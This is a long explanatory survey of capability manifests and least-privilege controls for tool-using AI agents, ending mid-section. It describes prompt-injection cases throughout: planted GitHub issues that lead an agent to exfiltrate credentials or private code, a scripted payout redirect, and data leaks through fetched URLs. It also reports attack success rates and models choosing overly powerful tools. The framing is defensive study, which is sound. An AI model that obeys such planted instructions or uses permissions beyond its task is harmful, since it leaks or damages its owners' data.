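# Capability manifests for AI agents: declaring tools and resources in advance as a least-privilege control

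## What a capability manifest is and what it is meant to do

A capability manifest is a list, written before an AI agent runs, of the tools and resources the agent may use. Similarly, Android and iOS developers declare in advance which permissions an app wants, and the app cannot reach the protected data or features until the user grants those permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents, whose add-ons could declare what they need and wait for the user's approval. A manifest is meant to give an agent only the access its work requires, to limit the harm when the agent makes a mistake or follows a stranger's instructions.

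### Agents, tools and credentials

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes AI agents as language models combined with tools, credentials and an objective, which then choose their own actions to pursue that objective. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or a file operation. The model reads a description of each available tool and writes a structured request for one of them. The software around the model, not the model itself, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step.

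Many tools come from tool servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a shared interface. This is usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a page of the standard, gives querying a database and calling another program's interface as typical uses. Independent developers write and distribute these servers, and *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number in public registries in the tens of thousands.

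Users can also extend an agent with skills. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a job calls for it. The user installs a skill by copying the folder to where the agent looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this copying is the only step the user approves. From then on, the skill works inside the agent's existing session, with access to its command line, files, network connection and credentials. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program has the access because of whose session it runs in, not because someone granted it for the job.

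A credential is what a program presents to a service to gain access. For agents it is usually a token, a string of characters that works like a password with limits attached. The service checks the token but not the task the agent is using it for, so it helps to distinguish permission from authority. A permission is one allowed operation on one resource, such as reading the issues of one repository. An agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through the tools and credentials it can reach. Authority can be much broader than permission. For example, an agent whose only permission is to run shell commands has authority over almost everything the user's account can access.

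The last concept is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text it reads for an instruction and follows it. Language models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. Chen and colleagues open with an imagined case in which a developer asks an agent to summarise recent issues (bug reports and requests) on the code-hosting site GitHub and update the documentation. One issue contains a hidden instruction to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's access to files, shell and network, so every step goes through as an ordinary local action, and the logs show only legitimate-looking tool calls.

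### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

The principle behind manifests dates to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

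Three of their other design principles matter for manifests. Access should be denied unless someone has given a reason to allow it, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something, which people notice, whereas they may not notice what a faulty list of prohibitions tends to let through. The system should check every access to every object. The controls should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply them correctly.

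Ordinary computing rarely follows the principle of least privilege. Parkinson and colleagues cite one study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the scripts that build and test software automatically, had more privilege than they needed. Agents make this existing problem harder, for reasons that involve the wording of the principle.

One difficulty is that a general-purpose agent's job is not fixed in advance. An engineer can read a payroll program's code and work out what it needs, but an agent's job is whatever the user types next, and the agent may discover halfway through that the job has further parts. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a single set of permissions large enough for all the tasks an agent supports will often exceed what any one task requires. A manifest is a static specification of who may do what, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought that provision for changing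 permissions during use was at least as important.

The other problem is untrusted text. In a conventional program, an unneeded permission often goes unused because no code calls on it, and an attacker must first find a bug to exploit it. An agent has no fixed code path, so anyone who can file an issue that it reads can try to redirect it. If they succeed, they can use any spare permission the agent holds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that the user who asked for the task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. A valid token is therefore no evidence to the service that the user wanted that particular action.

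### A worked case: summarising the issues of one repository

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server. The user logs it in with an older type of token that has the "repo" scope (a scope is a named bundle of permissions attached to a token). The token gives the agent access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, on every repository the user can access. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The agent needs only two read-only tools on that repository to do this.

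A manifest for the task could be very short. This one is an illustration, with invented names:

```yaml
task: summarise the open issues
repository: example-org/web-shop
allow:
  - list_issues    # read only
  - read_issue     # read only
everything_else: deny
expires: end of task
to_get_more: ask the owner
```

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in one of the issues telling the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it, as in an attack on a similar set-up that the security company Invariant Labs reported in 2025. The manifest doesn't keep the agent from seeing the instruction, because its task is to read issues, and the agent may well be deceived. But if something outside the model enforces the manifest, any attempt by the agent to open a private repository or publish anything will fail. The attacker could still make the summary misleading. Parkinson and colleagues similarly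 argue that a newer, fine-grained token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack.

### From declaration to asking again

The life of a manifest has five steps, and a failure at any of them can undo the rest.

Somebody first **declares** what the program or task needs. Chen and colleagues give an example declaration for a file-handling tool server. It lists two operations, reading and writing files, and confines both to a single workspace folder. Access lasts an hour or a hundred calls. If the folder limit were enforced, the agent in their opening scenario could not have used this server to read the cloud credentials, which are outside the workspace.

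Next, a person or a program **reviews** the declaration and decides whether it is reasonable. A reviewer can quickly judge a request for two read-only tools to summarize an issue, but a list of forty tools with names written for programmers is harder to assess. The manifest that Chen and colleagues sketch also includes the publisher's cryptographic signature, which lets a reviewer confirm who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but doesn't help the reviewer decide whether the requests are justified.

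Then someone **grants** the access, by issuing a token or switching tools on. This separate step is easy to overlook. A user could approve the short manifest above and then log the agent in with the old token, which would again give it access to every repository. Only the next step could then keep the agent within the manifest.

During the run, a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) or a gateway that all tool calls pass through enforces the manifest. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, is an extreme example. Its manifest covers inputs, outputs, network addresses and tools, and the system builds the agent's interfaces from the manifest alone, so the agent has no interface for requesting an operation that the manifest leaves out.

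Finally, somebody has to **ask again** when the agent needs something the list does not cover, or when the tool's publisher ships a new version that needs more access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent get wider access only through explicit authorisation, and never by inheriting it from broad permissions assigned at deployment. That is sound advice, though it makes the control depend more on the judgement of whoever answers the request.

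### Who writes the list

The author of a manifest matters because different authors know different things and want different things.

The publisher of a tool or skill knows its code but not the user's task, so the publisher's manifest has to cover everything the tool might do. The file-server manifest, for example, includes writing, although many users will only want to read. The publisher may also be careless or hostile.

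The agent's owner, meaning the user or organisation that runs it, knows what is valuable and has the strongest reason to protect it. In the scheme of Parkinson and colleagues, the owner sets an outer limit that the agent cannot exceed without a policy change. But owners have to write their limits before they know every task, and they have limited time to spend on them.

Software can write a manifest for a single task and discard it afterwards. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), a component called the Capability Governor does this for each session. For a summarising session, it lists four tools: one for reading files, one for fetching web pages and two for searching and reading the agent's memory. In other designs, a language model drafts the list from the user's request. Task manifests come closest to the 1975 wording, and they fit the Singapore document's advice that developers tie permissions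 to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity. However, somebody or something must correctly predict what the task will need, and a model making that prediction can allow too much or too little.

Websites are an unusual case. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a site's owner publish a file, agent-permissions.json, stating what visiting agents may do. Some of its rules allow or forbid an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, on particular elements of a page, with optional conditions. For example, an owner could let agents press the "Post" button at most ten times an hour, or require a human's confirmation before an agent follows a link. The file states broader guidelines, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users, in ordinary language because rules about page elements can't express them. It can also point agents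 to a programming interface the owner prefers them to use.

The model for this is robots.txt, the file site owners have used since 1994 to tell web crawlers which pages to leave alone. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is voluntary, and that the big search engines comply while scrapers trying to collect as much data as possible often do not. They expect their own file to rely on voluntary compliance too, and to suit shops, documentation and booking sites better than sites that depend on advertising. They also warn agent developers to treat the file as untrusted input, because a hostile site could plant a prompt injection in the guidelines.

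Such a file protects the site from agents, but it does little to protect users from their own agents. For example, a shop may let agents press "Buy", but that doesn't determine whether a particular customer's agent should buy anything.

### Enforced and advisory manifests

Two manifests with identical text can have different effects, depending on whether they are enforced. A sandbox or gateway applies an enforced manifest, so undeclared actions fail. An advisory manifest informs readers or spares them confirmation prompts, but it doesn't block any actions.

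Agent skills are the case most likely to mislead. The specification's optional "allowed-tools" field lists tools that the agent may run without asking first, but a newcomer would take it for a limit on which tools the agent can use. The specification's example lists two command-line programs and a file-reading tool. Pandey and colleagues report that in at least one major agent, the field removes the prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool callable, so a skill that lists only the file reader can still have the agent run a script.

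Similarly, the developer of a tool server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and the software that runs the agent may use the label to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. In a blog post on these labels, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls all of them hints. The developer of an untrusted server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The post suggests asking whether any proposed label is "a hint or a contract", and it leaves contracts to sandboxes, network controls and the systems that issue permissions.

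The same file can be advisory or enforced, depending on the software that reads it. An agent can ignore agent-permissions.json, and the file alone can't stop it. Marro and colleagues also wrote a software library that checks the file before the agent's browser clicks anything and blocks whatever the rules on page elements forbid. Those rules are enforced for an agent built on the library, but the file's guidelines in ordinary language remain advice to a model. The Capability Governor deliberately uses both methods. It tells the agent that only four tools exist, and it puts the others on a deny list that blocks them even if the agent tries to call them.

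The mistakes developers make should depend on whether a system enforces the manifest. If it does, a missing permission breaks the program while an unnecessary one causes the developer no trouble, so developers over-request, declaring more than the program needs. Without enforcement, a missing entry breaks nothing, and developers under-declare, leaving out things the program can do. Pandey and colleagues use this to explain why studies of phone apps and browser extensions mostly found over-requesting, while their own study found mostly under-declaration among skills that declare anything. Findings about one kind of manifest therefore don't carry over to the other. Evidence that skill authors declare badly, for example, is weak evidence about what they would do if a sandbox stopped their skill at the first undeclared action.

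### What the evidence has to answer

On paper, the manifest succeeds in the issue summary example because it limits the agent to two tools instead of about 40, and to one repository instead of all of them. Whether manifests work as a control depends on whether the assumptions in this example hold.

A manifest enforces least privilege only if somebody writes a short list. The publisher of a GitHub server has good reason to declare all its tools, and a user in a hurry has good reason to accept them. The first question is therefore how much real manifests declare beyond what programs need, how much they omit of what programs can do, and whether anything narrows these gaps.

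When the user moves on to another task, the agent often needs permissions it doesn't have. In the example of Parkinson and colleagues, the next task is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. If the user approves every request without reading it, the agent eventually gets the broad access that the manifest was meant to prevent. How agents get more permissions after the first approval, and how carefully people review those requests, therefore matter as much as the original list.

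The hardest question is whether a suitable list always exists. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding on each action when the agent attempts it, instead of granting broad trust at the start. For the issue summary, a short list written beforehand seems nearly sufficient. For "find out why the build fails and fix it", nobody may know which files, services or repositories matter until the agent has looked. A list broad enough to avoid interrupting the agent may then be too broad to protect anything.

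## Theory: listing permissions and handing over capabilities

"Capability" is an old technical term that most capability manifests use loosely. In *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of a 1984 book on capability-based computers, Levy credits the word to Dennis and Van Horn of MIT, who introduced it in 1966 in a design for an operating system shared by many programs. In that design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. A computation can't use an object without a capability for it.

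Unlike a capability, a manifest entry such as `read_issue` is only text that a gateway or sandbox looks up when the agent tries to call the tool. The agent supplies the name, and other software checks whether it is on the list. Separating the name from the right to use it can cause a kind of error that shortening or correcting the list won't fix.

### Hardy's compiler

The standard example is a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

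1. Tymshare installed a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Staff then changed the compiler to collect statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory.
3. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
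4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the licence and agreed, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

The compiler's licence was too broad, and a list that named only STAT would have protected BILL. But a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file. No shorter list prevents that, because the compiler has to write to STAT. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) retells the story with a compiler that has permission to write to BILL because it does the billing. The billing records are still lost, even though the compiler needs every permission it has.

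The problem arose because the compiler used Tymshare's authority to write to a file that the user had named. The compiler was a deputy acting for both, and it could not indicate to the operating system whose authority it was using for each request.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler can't refuse names outside the user's own directory, since users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because some people have legitimate access to that directory. A check for BILL alone would miss other sensitive files and need updating whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and programs also needed authority over things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

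Hardy's own solution is to pass capabilities instead of names. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and each user gives it a capability for the debugging file. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second. A user without access to BILL has no BILL capability to give the compiler, and typing the file's name has no effect.

### Why the two arrangements differ

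In theory, permission lists and capabilities can hold the same information. Both can be represented in a table with a row for each program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access control list is one column, stored with the resource, and a program's capabilities are one row. Many computer scientists concluded that the two are equivalent, a conclusion Miller and colleagues call a myth.

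Miller and colleagues' main objection is that programs in a list-based system refer to files by names that exist independently of any right to use them, so anybody can supply one. A program's authority is also ambient, which means the program doesn't select which of its rights it is exercising. They compare this to a door without a key that opens by magic for anyone deemed worthy. Rajani, Garg and Rezk have since proved in a formal model that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*).

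Capabilities make confusion less likely, but they don't rule it out. A program with a separate capability for each purpose can still go wrong if it tries all of them on each request until one works. It has to keep track of what each capability is for.

### The agent as a deputy

An agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense. Its authority comes from its owner, but the file paths, account numbers and addresses it acts on may come from anything it has read. In the issue-summary example, the manifest worked because both tools could only read, and only in one repository. If the owner adds a tool for posting comments so that the agent can also answer simple questions, an injected instruction can make the agent post a link to a malicious site under the owner's name, using a permission that the manifest lists for a legitimate purpose.

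Phone and browser platforms have a related problem. In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues describe how an app without a permission can get another app that has it to perform the restricted action.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three public toolkits for building agents, LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the particular values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration on a mock merchant account, a scripted model output contained a call to redirect payouts to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain made the change because the tool was available and the account number was well formed.

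Because the output was scripted, the demonstration covers only what happens after a model has been deceived. How often that happens seems to depend heavily on the model. In a companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the attacker's action in about 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in about 19%.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a more detailed list. It checks the arguments of each call against values the operator approved beforehand, and it caps payments. It blocked all 48 prepared bypass attempts, and all 29 unauthorised calls in a run where an attacking model could read the reason for each refusal and try again. An earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", because such a value doesn't count as larger than the cap. Approving values in advance should work well for payout accounts, which a merchant already knows, but it is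 less useful for a recipient the user first mentions in the request itself.

An earlier use of "capabilities" for a list of permissions should worry the designers of manifests. POSIX capabilities, a Unix mechanism, are a fixed set of flags, one of which grants the power to change the owner of any file on the system. Miller and colleagues point out that a fixed set can't express access to one particular newly created file, so the mechanism can't support least privilege by itself. A manifest made up only of tool names has the same weakness.

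Strict capabilities would solve only part of the agent's problem. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, so a programmer could make it send debugging output through the user's capability every time. A language model, however, chooses which capability to use based on text that an attacker may have partly written. If the model has one capability for a private folder and another for a public web page, injected text can cause it to copy from the first to the second. The model still can't reach anything the owner never handed over, even if the text names it, so the protection depends on the owner handing over very little.

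### Passing on less, and taking it back

Granting limited access is easier if the holder of a capability can pass on a weaker version of it, which is called attenuation. An agent that can read and write a folder could give a helper agent a read-only capability for it, and the helper could narrow that capability further but never widen it.

The systems that Miller and colleagues defend address the common worry that helpers will pass their access to anyone they like. The operating system or programming language protects capabilities, so a program can't copy one out as text. A program can send a capability only to another program that it can already reach. If the owner gives a helper no connection to the outside, the helper has no one to pass its access to.

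Access granted through a capability can be revoked if it goes through a forwarder. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are programs, and Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. Alice creates a forwarder that relays messages to Carol, gives Bob a capability for it, and keeps control of the forwarder. When Alice switches the forwarder off, Bob still has the capability, but neither Bob nor any program Bob shared it with can use it to reach Carol. Redell described this method in 1974, so the belief that capabilities can't be revoked was outdated long before Miller and colleagues argued against it.

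Parts of this also work on ordinary operating systems. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to FreeBSD, a version of Unix, by building on file descriptors. A file descriptor is a number that a program receives when it opens a file and then uses to read or write it. Programs can't forge descriptors but can pass them to each other, so descriptors are already close to capabilities. But they carry too many rights. Even with a read-only descriptor, a program can change some of the file's settings. Capsicum therefore adds a list of the rights a descriptor grants, chosen from about 60. When a program makes a new capability from an old one, it can request only rights that the old one has.

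Capsicum also has a "capability mode". Once a program enters it, neither that program nor any program it starts can leave the mode or open files by their global names. With a capability for the directory `/lib`, a program can open `libc.so.7` inside it, but requests for `/etc/passwd` or `../etc/passwd` fail. University lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, apply file descriptors to Hardy's case. A small launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which has no ambient authority to misuse.

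Capsicum has something like a manifest. An application can list the descriptors that a sandboxed component will receive, and the component looks them up by name. The list itself gives the component access, which a manifest for an agent rarely does.

### Granting access by choosing

Even a list of real capabilities requires somebody to know beforehand which files the program will need. A file picker removes that requirement. When a user selects a photo in the system's own dialog box, the selection both identifies the file and gives the app permission to open it, so the manifest doesn't have to list the photo.

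*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this from files to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources. Each resource has its own button. When the user presses the camera button in an app, for example, that app can take a picture. An app can place the button on its screen but can't press it or cover it up. The button responds only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't make it appear just as the user is about to tap there.

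Roesner and colleagues object to manifests that users have to approve at installation, because users decide out of context and the app keeps its access permanently. They would still have each app declare the most access it may ever need in a manifest that users never see. The operating system would enforce that limit if an attacker took over the app.

For the issue summary, the owner could pick the repository from a menu that the model doesn't control, and the agent would get access to that repository alone. This suits tasks whose materials the user can point to, but works much less well for an agent that runs overnight, when nobody is there to choose the next file. A file the user chooses can also contain malicious content, which Roesner and colleagues left out of scope but which is a main route of attack on agents.

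### Agent libOS: a ceiling and separate capabilities

Two agent designs from 2026 combine a permission list with capabilities. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the layer of software between an agent and the resources it uses) for agents that load new skills and write their own tools as they work. Such an agent keeps finding new things to ask for, and Zhang aims to prevent this from ever giving it new rights over existing resources.

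The operator can write a Task Authority Manifest, which limits what the agent and any processes it starts may do or request during the task. Access comes from separate Capabilities, each of which covers particular rights on a particular resource and may expire or have a limited number of uses. An operation goes ahead only if the agent has a matching Capability, the manifest permits it, a policy or a person has approved it, and enough of the budget remains. Neither a generous manifest nor a person's approval can therefore replace a missing Capability, and a broad Capability gives no access beyond what the manifest permits.

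The ceiling exists only if the operator writes one. Otherwise, the runtime creates a default record that doesn't limit what the operator deliberately grants later. If the manifest omits the field for outside effects, it adds no restriction on those effects, but an empty list forbids them all. In an older version of the format, an empty list meant no restriction.

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks. It carried out 119 effects, none of them unauthorised, and refused no legitimate ones. A simple wrapper that passed tool calls straight through carried out 29 effects, 20 of them unauthorised. Another wrapper, which asked for confirmation, also let through 20 unauthorised effects. Both wrappers were deliberately crude, so beating them proves little. The tests that removed parts of the runtime are more informative. One unauthorised effect got through without attenuation for copied processes,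 and two got through without separate memory areas for processes. But Zhang never removed the manifest, so the results don't show how much the manifest's ceiling adds to the Capabilities.

The script also replaced the model's judgement. All 12 further runs with a real model were safe and completed the task, but they covered only one model and a small set of tasks. Zhang acknowledges that an injected instruction can still cause a harmful action if the task's policy permits it.

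### AgentCap: a token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) makes the permission decision at each tool call. The model outputs a proposed call and a declared intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine outside the model checks the request against rules the developer wrote. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token, which a gateway verifies before forwarding the call to the tool server.

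In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. To get one, the agent must already have a valid token for looking up the balance and must declare one of the two intents that the policy allows. The engine also refuses a token that would complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already has.

An agent can pass a token to a helper only in attenuated form. If the original token covers action *a* on resource *r*, with *b* calls, expiry time *e* and *d* further handovers allowed, the helper's token must satisfy:

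*a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d*

This rule is stricter than Capsicum because the right to pass a token on always runs out. It is also clumsier because the resource has to stay the same, so an agent with a token for a folder can't use the rule to give its helper a token for just one file in it.

The declared intent offers less protection than it seems to, because a deceived model can still declare an acceptable one. The check on arguments probably protects more. The engine records where values came from and rejects a payment recipient that appears only in untrusted material, such as a transaction record the agent has read. Hardy's compiler lacked a similar check. AgentCap still separates the name, which the model supplies, from the right, which the engine supplies, but the engine takes account of where the name came from.

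Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested two OpenAI models on two standard collections of tasks with planted instructions, using 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeding without AgentCap | Attacks succeeding with AgentCap | Loss in tasks completed when not under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
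| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These reductions are large and the drawbacks moderate, though each figure comes from a single run. A more serious limitation is that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the rules by hand, using the tool descriptions and the benchmarks' own user tasks, and fixed them before the tests. The owner of a general-purpose agent has no such list of future tasks. Still, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks, AgentCap completed 78% of the tasks, against 68% for Progent, a system in which the model generates the policy. Progent often blocked legitimate calls because its policy didn't cover their arguments.

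Some of the remaining attacks were only meant to change what the agent wrote, which no check on tool calls can stop. The others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Rules can also accidentally be too strict. In a customer-service example, a policy-analysis program showed that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because the prerequisite for that permission conflicted with the forbidden combinations.

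### Existing services

Hardy would probably have been sceptical of adding capabilities to today's services. Some earlier systems had added them to traditional mechanisms and ended up with the drawbacks of both, and Hardy concluded that capabilities had to be the foundation. GitHub, email providers and banks accept account tokens and look up names in their own way, and an agent's owner can't rebuild them on capabilities.

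Capsicum is a partial answer, since it brought capabilities to Unix gradually. Watson and colleagues sandboxed tcpdump, a network-monitoring program, by changing about ten lines of code, and the Chromium browser by changing about 100. But they could modify both the operating system and the programs, whereas the user of a remote service can't modify the service or the system it runs on. Even with that access, they describe adapting applications as non-trivial, because someone has to work out everything a program depends on.

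The better solution is to put a gateway in front of the service. The broad credential stays behind the gateway, and the agent gets only narrow, short-lived tokens that the gateway accepts. The service doesn't have to change. AgentCap does this for tool servers, and each of its checks takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. Mellafe Zuvic argues that ScopeGate's check could likewise run inside the application, in a proxy beside it or in a central gateway, as long as every call with side effects goes through the check and the model can't influence the policy.

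Those conditions are demanding. If the agent also has a command line and finds the GitHub token in a configuration file, it can bypass the gateway and call GitHub directly, so a container or some other barrier has to block that route. The gateway is also a deputy itself, because it sends the service the same broad credential on every call, so a mistake in its rules can expose everything the credential reaches. Where a service offers narrow tokens, as GitHub does, it makes sense for the gateway to use one, so that such a mistake exposes one repository instead of the whole account.

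## Theory: what a list fixed in advance cannot bound

A gateway can enforce a manifest perfectly and still leave the agent with too much authority, because the problem may be in the list itself. Five limits apply even when whoever writes the list is careful and honest.

### One list for many tasks

In set notation, a manifest *M* is a set of pairs, each made up of an operation and a resource. Let *N(t)* be the pairs that a task *t* needs. If the owner wants one manifest to cover *n* tasks without further requests, it has to contain everything that any of them needs:

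*M ⊇ N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₙ)*

During task *t*, the agent also holds *M \ N(t)*, the pairs in the manifest that the task doesn't need. Every task runs without excess only if all the tasks need exactly the same pairs. Adding a new kind of task can enlarge the union but never shrink it.

In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, a user has access to 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If each of about 40 tools works on every repository, the agent can use about 2,000 tool-repository pairs. Summarising the issues of one repository takes two of them, or 0.1%. Sixteen of the tools can write, so about 800 of the unneeded pairs can change something. The count is crude because it gives reading a label the same weight as deleting a file, but the unneeded access would be large under any reasonable weighting.

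The excess can matter even without an attacker. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models on 544 scenarios, in which six of them chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

A task manifest leaves out tools that only other tasks need, but it must still list every tool that any step of its own task needs. An agent fixing a failing build reads code before it writes any, yet a list for the whole task grants write access from the start. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, therefore recalculate the available tools at every step. In their example, an agent can't call the tool for sending email until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. This gets much closer to least privilege, but the list no longer stays the same throughout the run.

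### More than one smallest list

The principle of least privilege refers to "the least set of privileges", which assumes that such a set exists. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this assumption against Microsoft's and Google's published tables of what each permission allows. Microsoft's tables cover Graph, the interface to its cloud services.

Xu's method has three steps:

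1. For any set of permissions *F*, collect all the operations it allows. Xu calls this the footprint, *A(F)*.
2. Keep the sets that are sufficient for the task, meaning that *A(F)* contains every operation in it.
3. Discard a sufficient set if another one has a footprint that lies strictly inside its own. The sets that remain are minimal.

"Smaller" here means that one footprint lies inside the other, not that it has fewer operations. Two minimal sets can each allow something the other doesn't, and then neither is smaller. Mathematicians call a collection of sets an antichain when none of them contains another.

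Xu found more than one minimal set for 29.8% to 33.3% of Graph tasks, depending on the type of authorisation, and for 3.2% of Google tasks that covered one kind of resource. The highest Graph figure comes from only 24 tasks, and the other two from 493 and 450. Google's rate is probably lower because its permissions are more finely divided. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, for example by grouping operations with similar addresses, so the rates don't measure how often working agents encounter this problem.

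One of the Google tasks is to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. Two permissions are minimal for it:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations that change something |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

The principle of least privilege does not determine which to choose. An owner who mainly fears leaks would choose the first, and one who mainly fears damage would choose the second.

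Many ties are easier to settle than this one. For a Graph task about managing permission grants, one minimal permission allows 355 operations and the other allows 11, and most owners would presumably choose the second. Xu compared rival sets by operations allowed, changes allowed, services reached and access to administrative functions. In 28.7% of the Google pairs and 15.7% to 23.4% of the pairs in the two main Graph modes, one set was lower on one of these measures but higher on another. In the remaining pairs, an owner could choose without trading one of these risks against another.

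Someone still has to recognize the better choice. Microsoft's four-level privilege scale does not distinguish the two permissions in the Graph example, because both are rated level 4. Six frontier models, asked to pick the option that granted the least additional authority, chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures and better on at least one. A model that writes task manifests could therefore pass a minimality test while regularly choosing the worse list.

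Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. A service provider can also remove a tie by creating a permission that covers only what the two alternatives have in common. This always works in principle, because both footprints contain the whole task and so their overlap does too. In practice, the provider has to consider the new permission worth offering, which seems most likely when it only subdivides an existing area.

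### Permissions that are harmless apart

Each entry in a manifest is approved separately, but the agent may use them together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If any one is missing, a planted instruction can't get private data to an attacker. GitHub's MCP server provided all three, since it could read private repositories, read issues filed by strangers, and publish text in pull requests (proposed changes to a project).

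Tools that can send data out are easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can leak data, even if it only loads an image, because the address it requests can contain the stolen text. Even a very short manifest can allow this. The Capability Governor's list for a summarising session has four tools, none of which appears to change anything. But if the files are private and the fetching tool accepts any address, the list contains the whole trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

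Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without a fresh session, the agent shouldn't run autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. The rule follows an older one for the Chromium browser, which Willison described in *Chromium Docs* (2025). Under that rule, Chromium's developers may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

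Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Its designers could let it read only mail from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. Each option stops a spam email from making the assistant forward the inbox to an attacker, but also makes the assistant less useful.

Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, whereas Meta's third property also includes destructive actions. But in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and changing state "safe", although that combination can cause harm without private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that the second property covers every system that matters, so an agent without it can change things only in places like a closed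 test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but the rule now depends heavily on what the designer counts as a sensitive system.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the general argument in mathematical form. Suppose one agent has ability *u₁*, another has *u₂*, and a forbidden result *f* requires both:

*{u₁, u₂} → f*

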